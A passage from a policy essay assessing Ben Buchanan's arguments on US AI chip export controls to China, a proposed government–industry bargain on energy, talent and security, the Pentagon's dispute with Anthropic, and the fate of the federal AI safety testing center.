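Supporters of chip sales say the sales keep China dependent on the United States. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that every H200 sold takes money from Chinese chip designers, pays for American research and keeps China's leading AI companies on American technology. Sales can create this dependence because developers who have built their programs around Nvidia's software find it hard to switch.

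Dmitri Alperovitch, after whom Buchanan's professorship is named, rejected the argument in *The Wall Street Journal*. *America's chip export controls are working* (Asia Times, 2026) quotes his prediction that China "will take Nvidia chips while they are available", train competing models on them and keep investing in Huawei.

Beijing has been even warier than he predicted. It ordered regulators to check Nvidia's chips for "loopholes and back doors", the historian Chris Miller writes in *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas*. It then barred Chinese companies from buying the H20, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. These actions show that Beijing does not intend to become dependent on foreign chips. But they also weaken Buchanan's warning, since allowing sales helps China less if Beijing stops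 its companies from buying.

Other critics say the controls push China to build its own industry. Lawfare cites Federal Reserve research that found chip controls cut the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion and led Chinese buyers to turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. Just Security's *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration* adds that constant reversals over the H20 and H200 gave customers another reason to choose Huawei, whose supply does not depend on deals with Washington.

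Yet the same article cites Miller's estimate that China has spent the equivalent of the entire CHIPS Act, the $52.7 billion American subsidy law of 2022, in virtually every year since 2014. This undercuts part of the argument, because the controls cannot have caused a chip programme that began eight years before them. They probably gave private Chinese companies, which might otherwise have stayed with Nvidia, a reason to buy the programme's chips. The programme's output depends on machines and memory. In late 2025, the House Select Committee on China said controls on both had kept Chinese manufacturers from making AI chips at scale, and cited a report that Beijing was rationing factory capacity in Huawei's favour.

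### Tools and enforcement

Chipmaking machines may therefore be a better target for export controls than chips. Just Security quotes the saying that it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Only a few companies, all in allied countries, make the most advanced equipment, and the machines are too large to smuggle. Chris McGuire, who worked on the 2022 controls with Buchanan, told Congress that equipment controls were America's "single most decisive leverage point" in the technology contest (McGuire, 2025).

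Buchanan wants to restrict both advanced chips and the equipment used to make them, and the difference in how quickly these controls work supports him. Limits on equipment take years to affect how many advanced chips China can make, while an imported chip can be used to train a model as soon as it is installed. If Washington restricted only the equipment, China could buy the chips it couldn't make.

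Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best counterargument to the controls was that the government could write the rules but not enforce them, because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security was "chronically underfunded". He said he never heard this argument at the time. He rejects it, saying the government could build the capacity. But he had told CSIS, quoting a saying from the bureau, that "you don't dam half a river", and conceded that weak enforcement would threaten the logic of the whole policy.

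Enforcement of the controls still has gaps. In July 2026, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, described his enforcement unit as overburdened and asked for another $215 million, according to Legis1. In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some of its sales. The controls have some value despite smuggling, because illicit chips cost more and are harder to assemble into large, well-maintained clusters. But Buchanan's case depends on better enforcement, and he has shown only that enforcement could improve.

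### What China can buy

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security turned Trump's H200 decision into a rule. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse a licence for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and the bureau now judges those applications case by case. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. Exporters must show that American customers will not face delays, and an independent laboratory must test samples. A company's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number it has shipped to American customers. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate of around 2 million H200s sold in the United States, which would allow about 1 million for China.

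Companies asked to send China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US government approved 879,000. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have ties to the Chinese military.

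Far fewer chips have arrived than were approved. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Beijing's own import licences in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In November, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that Nvidia had then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in a single quarter before it stopped shipping them. At an illustrative $25,000 a chip, that would be 96,000 chips, about a ninth of the number approved.

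Chinese companies have also rented American chips in foreign data centres without importing any. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule is too recent to have affected any model now on the market.

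### The gap between Chinese and American models

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the strongest model anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap is wider in hacking, where Epoch AI (2026) put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Neither comparison includes unreleased models.

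A 2025 commentary in Fortune had already concluded that the controls "have barely slowed China down". A gap of three months seems to support that but doesn't prove it, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if China had been free to buy chips since 2022. The gap might have closed entirely without the controls.

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes the comparison even harder. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026). Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that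 the conduct Washington complained of involved fraudulent access to American models as well as smuggled chips. Chip controls cannot stop a company from copying answers. If copying explains much of China's progress, a small gap is little evidence of whether the chip shortage is hurting Chinese developers.

The effect of losing access to chips is a better test. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas Nvidia chips entirely. Moonshot has an interest in the outcome, but its forecast fits what Liang and Wang said earlier. Compute appears to constrain Chinese developers, though this has not given the United States a large lead.

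The number of chips a country has also determines how many copies of a model it can run. Rankings of the best models do not measure this, and neither does market share. FDD Action (2026) estimates that Chinese models' share of worldwide AI use, measured in the text they process, rose from about 1 per cent in 2025 to about 30 per cent in 2026. This is evidence that China is winning users, but not of how much compute it has, because customers in other countries can run downloadable Chinese models on American chips.

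Buchanan values the lead for the time it provides, but three months, or even seven, is very little for a government that took most of two years to issue the first controls.

Congress wants to tighten chip export controls. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict chip sales to China, despite opposition from a prominent figure in the White House, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The Chip Security Act would make companies verify that their chips remain in authorised locations, though hardware controls alone probably cannot stop China's progress, according to WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Another bipartisan bill, described in CSET's *AI & Tech Brief* (2026), would expand the controls on chip-making equipment and press allies to match them. Buchanan wishes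 his own administration had done something similar. By 3 December, lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill and seeking Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

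## What government and AI companies owe each other

The US government can restrict chip exports on its own authority, but it needs AI companies for most of the other things Buchanan wants from AI. The government paid for the early development of nuclear weapons, spy satellites and jet aircraft, even where private firms did the work. It also funded AI research for decades, but it had largely stopped by the 1990s, and the current generation of models came from companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In a 2026 interview with the podcast Practical AI, Buchanan said the last revolutionary technology to come from the private sector in this way was probably the railway.

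As a result, officials no longer learn how a technology works by paying for it, and they can't steer it by choosing what to fund. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, proposed an exchange to deal with both problems. Its central warning is that "the American way of developing AI is reaching its limits". Investors have been willing to pay for data centres because AI sells, but companies cannot get enough electricity, foreign scientists or protection from spies without the government's help. In return, companies would help security agencies adopt AI and work with officials to keep it from undermining democracy.

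### What the government would supply

The energy proposal starts from Anthropic's estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028. By then, data centres could consume up to 12 per cent of the country's electricity. The United States added almost no net capacity between 2005 and 2020. It added more than 100 gigawatts after Biden took office, but Buchanan and Collins say Trump has since gutted important parts of the expansion, including transmission projects. They want the government to speed up permits and grid connections while the companies pay for construction. Otherwise, they expect developers to train models in places such as the Gulf, where a government angry with Washington could switch off the power.

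Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate because it wants this help, and the essay discloses that Buchanan advises the company. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which is better evidence than the comparison Buchanan and Collins make. They point out that China has installed over 90 gigawatts of clean capacity in a single month, almost double what American AI firms will need. But much of that is solar, and solar panels produce perhaps 15 per cent of their maximum output on average. If all 90 gigawatts were solar, they would supply an average of about 13.5 gigawatts.

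The essay cites a Georgetown study of research from 2010 to 2021, which found that 70 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States came from abroad. Immigrants co-founded 65 per cent of the leading American AI companies. Biden's officials made it easier for such people to get visas. In September 2025, the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee on applications for the H-1B visa, which many skilled workers use. Buchanan and Collins also warn of a 30 to 40 per cent fall in international enrolment at American universities, but that overstates a forecast by NAFSA, an association of international educators, which expected new enrolments to fall that much and the total to fall by about 15 per cent.

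The security proposal is mainly about protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them gets the model without paying to train it. Spies also want the algorithmic tricks that let developers do more with the same chips, and these tricks are especially valuable to a country short of chips. The government would warn companies about foreign hackers, help them vet foreign staff and advise them on security. Companies doing national security work would have to meet standards like those for defence contractors.

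These proposals are in tension, because a company that hires more foreign scientists has more people to vet. The essay's example of espionage involves an insider, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer indicted in March 2024 for allegedly passing AI chip designs to China. Buchanan and Collins do not say how strict the vetting should be or how long recruits should have to wait for it. Better security would also do little to stop distillation, because distillation doesn't require breaking into a company's systems.

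### The tank and the nuclear navy

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the United States is in three contests with China: to build the best models, to spread them around the world and to use them for national security. Abroad, American firms compete with cheaper Chinese chips and freely downloadable models that Beijing promotes. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* concludes that the Trump administration's many initiatives do not yet form a strategy.

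Buchanan is most worried about national security. He is "deathly afraid" that American companies will invent AI and another country will work out how to fight with it. He compares this to the history of the tank, which Britain and France invented during the First World War but Germany was the first to master. In 1940 France had roughly as many tanks as Germany, many with thicker armour, but the Germans concentrated theirs in fast-moving divisions with radios and air support, and broke through.

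Buchanan says agencies must get new models onto classified networks soon after release and redesign their work around them, as factory owners had to rebuild for electricity. He accepts that the Pentagon should move somewhat more slowly than a start-up, because lives depend on its work.

He also wants someone to take charge, as Admiral Hyman Rickover did in building the US Navy's nuclear fleet from the 1950s onwards. That person would need money, ambition and protection from above. Buchanan suspects that the defence bureaucracy would obstruct them, though he admits he has never worked in the Pentagon or an intelligence agency. He is concerned about departures, such as the firing of Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's chief AI officer.

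The government paid for Rickover's reactors and owned them, so he could dictate terms to contractors. An official buying AI today lacks that advantage, because the government is one customer among many and the seller may have its own views on how the military should use the product.

The Biden administration tried to manage that relationship through its National Security Memorandum on AI. The memorandum promoted the use of commercial AI and set limits meant to prevent human rights abuses and domestic surveillance. Buchanan and Collins call these protections essential to earning the trust of developers and the public. In late 2025, they wrote that Trump had not repealed the memorandum but had made little progress on it and had removed some of the senior experts needed to carry it out.

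Buchanan does not want to ban autonomous weapons altogether. He told Practical AI that the right amount of autonomy depends on the use, and that missile defence has long relied on it. By his count, the Biden administration persuaded about 58 countries to endorse shared principles for military AI.

### Hacking, safety tests and speech

Buchanan expects AI to affect national security soonest through hacking. Much hacking depends on software flaws that an intruder can exploit and a defender can patch. In 2016, when DARPA held a contest for automated hacking systems, the machines were far worse than the best human hackers. Ten years later, Buchanan could point to an Anthropic model that had found about 500 serious flaws in open-source software, some of them years old.

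Buchanan expects a dangerous transition before defenders gain the upper hand, if they ever do. If a tool could find every flaw, programmers would run it before releasing software, leaving attackers much less to exploit. But older software will stay in use for years, and finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it and users install the fix. Buchanan says too few organisations follow basic security practices, so better tools alone won't give defenders the advantage.

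Buchanan argues for narrow regulation to manage unlikely but catastrophic risks, chiefly biological and cyber attacks, that no company has enough reason to address. He still defends the reporting rule in Biden's executive order, which Trump has repealed. He told ChinaTalk that one chief executive had estimated that complying took about one employee's working day per year.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the rule was a burden, but it also shows how little the rule required. Companies had to report their results but didn't have to pass a test, so officials could have learned that a model was dangerous without having the power to stop its release. Buchanan and Collins accept that the government would have to consider "sweeping regulations" if a single user could cause a catastrophe, but they don't say how much evidence of that danger would be enough.

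Outside national security, Buchanan opposes government control of model output, such as a requirement that answers reflect a particular political view. He is certain it is wrong for a chatbot to help a teenager commit suicide, but he questions whether regulating this is the federal government's job. His distinction is easy to apply to political opinions but harder to apply elsewhere, because some output, such as instructions for making a pathogen, is also a national security matter.

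Buchanan argues that safety rules can speed up a technology, again citing the railways. Early American trains derailed or came apart, killing thousands of people. Standard track, air brakes and better couplings made them safer and let them go faster. Buchanan told Practical AI that he tries to resist analogies. This one partly weakens his argument, because Congress made air brakes and automatic couplers compulsory in 1893, whereas he and Collins want AI companies to keep working with government testers voluntarily.

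### Who gains from talk of a race

In an op-ed on the AI Now Institute's website, Glickman, Kak and Myers West argue that large AI companies use fear of China to make any limit on their power look unpatriotic. They add that countries have often promoted national monopolies without becoming more competitive.

Part of this criticism applies to the grand bargain. Large AI developers want faster permits, more visas and help with security. Buchanan and Collins do say that companies should pay for the energy they need, and they list concentrated economic power among AI's dangers. But they don't make the government's help conditional on companies accepting binding safety tests or stricter competition rules. The railways are a warning here too. Congress began giving them land in 1850 but did not create a federal regulator until 1887, when they were already rich and powerful enough to resist it.

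The historical objection to a "race" applies less to Buchanan. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". Buchanan's three contests have no common finish line, although his essay's subtitle still refers to what America needs to "win the innovation race".

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, who argue for restraint in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, reject more of his reasoning. They argue that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure, so China's progress in AI matters only if it could threaten the American homeland. They prefer trade and diplomacy to coercion, partly because China can retaliate. It controls 98 per cent of the world's supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips, and processes 90 per cent of rare earth minerals.

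Yet they also want the government to support AI infrastructure and cheap energy, and they oppose immigration policies that keep talent out. Much of the bargain would make sense even to someone who saw no race with China. Their deterrence argument is less convincing on hacking, because nuclear-armed states have spied on one another's networks for decades without fearing nuclear war.

Buchanan told Practical AI that he wanted the United States to have a big enough lead over China to "spend it on safety", so that companies would not cut corners to stay ahead. Even a much longer lead than today's would not guarantee that, because American developers also compete with one another and have no reason to slow down just because Chinese companies are further behind. The government would have to make them use the time for safety, and voluntary testing does not do that.

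### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over a question the grand bargain had left open. Anthropic was willing to supply the military but wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It refused a contract that would have allowed the use of Claude for "all lawful purposes" (Rosen, *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, 2026).

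On 27 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, Duffy writes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. In an open letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation, *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic*, leaders in defence and technology called it a "category error" to use this power against an American firm, because Congress had created the power to keep out foreign adversaries.

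The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump's War Department* quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that Anthropic's "policy bias" could get into weapons that contractors designed with Claude. Nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned, so a buyer has some reason to care about its maker's intentions. But Hegseth planned to keep using Anthropic's services for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal that same evening and said it included both restrictions Anthropic had wanted, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*. If so, the restrictions alone cannot explain why the Pentagon punished Anthropic.

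The courts have disagreed. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in August a federal court in California found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

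Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It warns that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

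Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, declined to discuss its dispute with the Pentagon on Practical AI. In his essay, he assumes companies and the government will agree on limits and offers no procedure for when they don't. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight, but a company can normally turn down a contract and let the government buy elsewhere. By blacklisting Anthropic, the Pentagon gave other developers a reason to avoid military work, which is the opposite of what Buchanan wants.

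The war in Iran also complicates Buchanan's fear that the military will adopt AI too slowly. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

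Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). A developer that can't find out how the military has used its model will struggle to enforce any limits in its contract. Whatever caused the deaths in Minab, a military that can pick targets this quickly must be able to check them just as fast.

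### The AI Safety Institute's successor

The government also needs people who understand AI well enough to negotiate with the companies that build it. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that companies had asked for help with biological risks, which the government understood better than they did, and that this was one reason for creating the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Buchanan and Collins praised the center in 2025 as a "valuable initial step", citing its work with Anthropic and the Department of Energy to test whether models had dangerous knowledge of nuclear weapons.

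It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November, said that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Even OpenAI, whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

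Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

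Buchanan's career gives some support to the second view, since he got the chip controls through from inside the White House. But a testing body also has to persuade outsiders that its results are honest. No public evidence shows that the White House has altered any results, but neither Congress nor the public can check while the center publishes nothing. This has mattered more since September, when Trump asked AI companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact without saying how his administration would monitor them.
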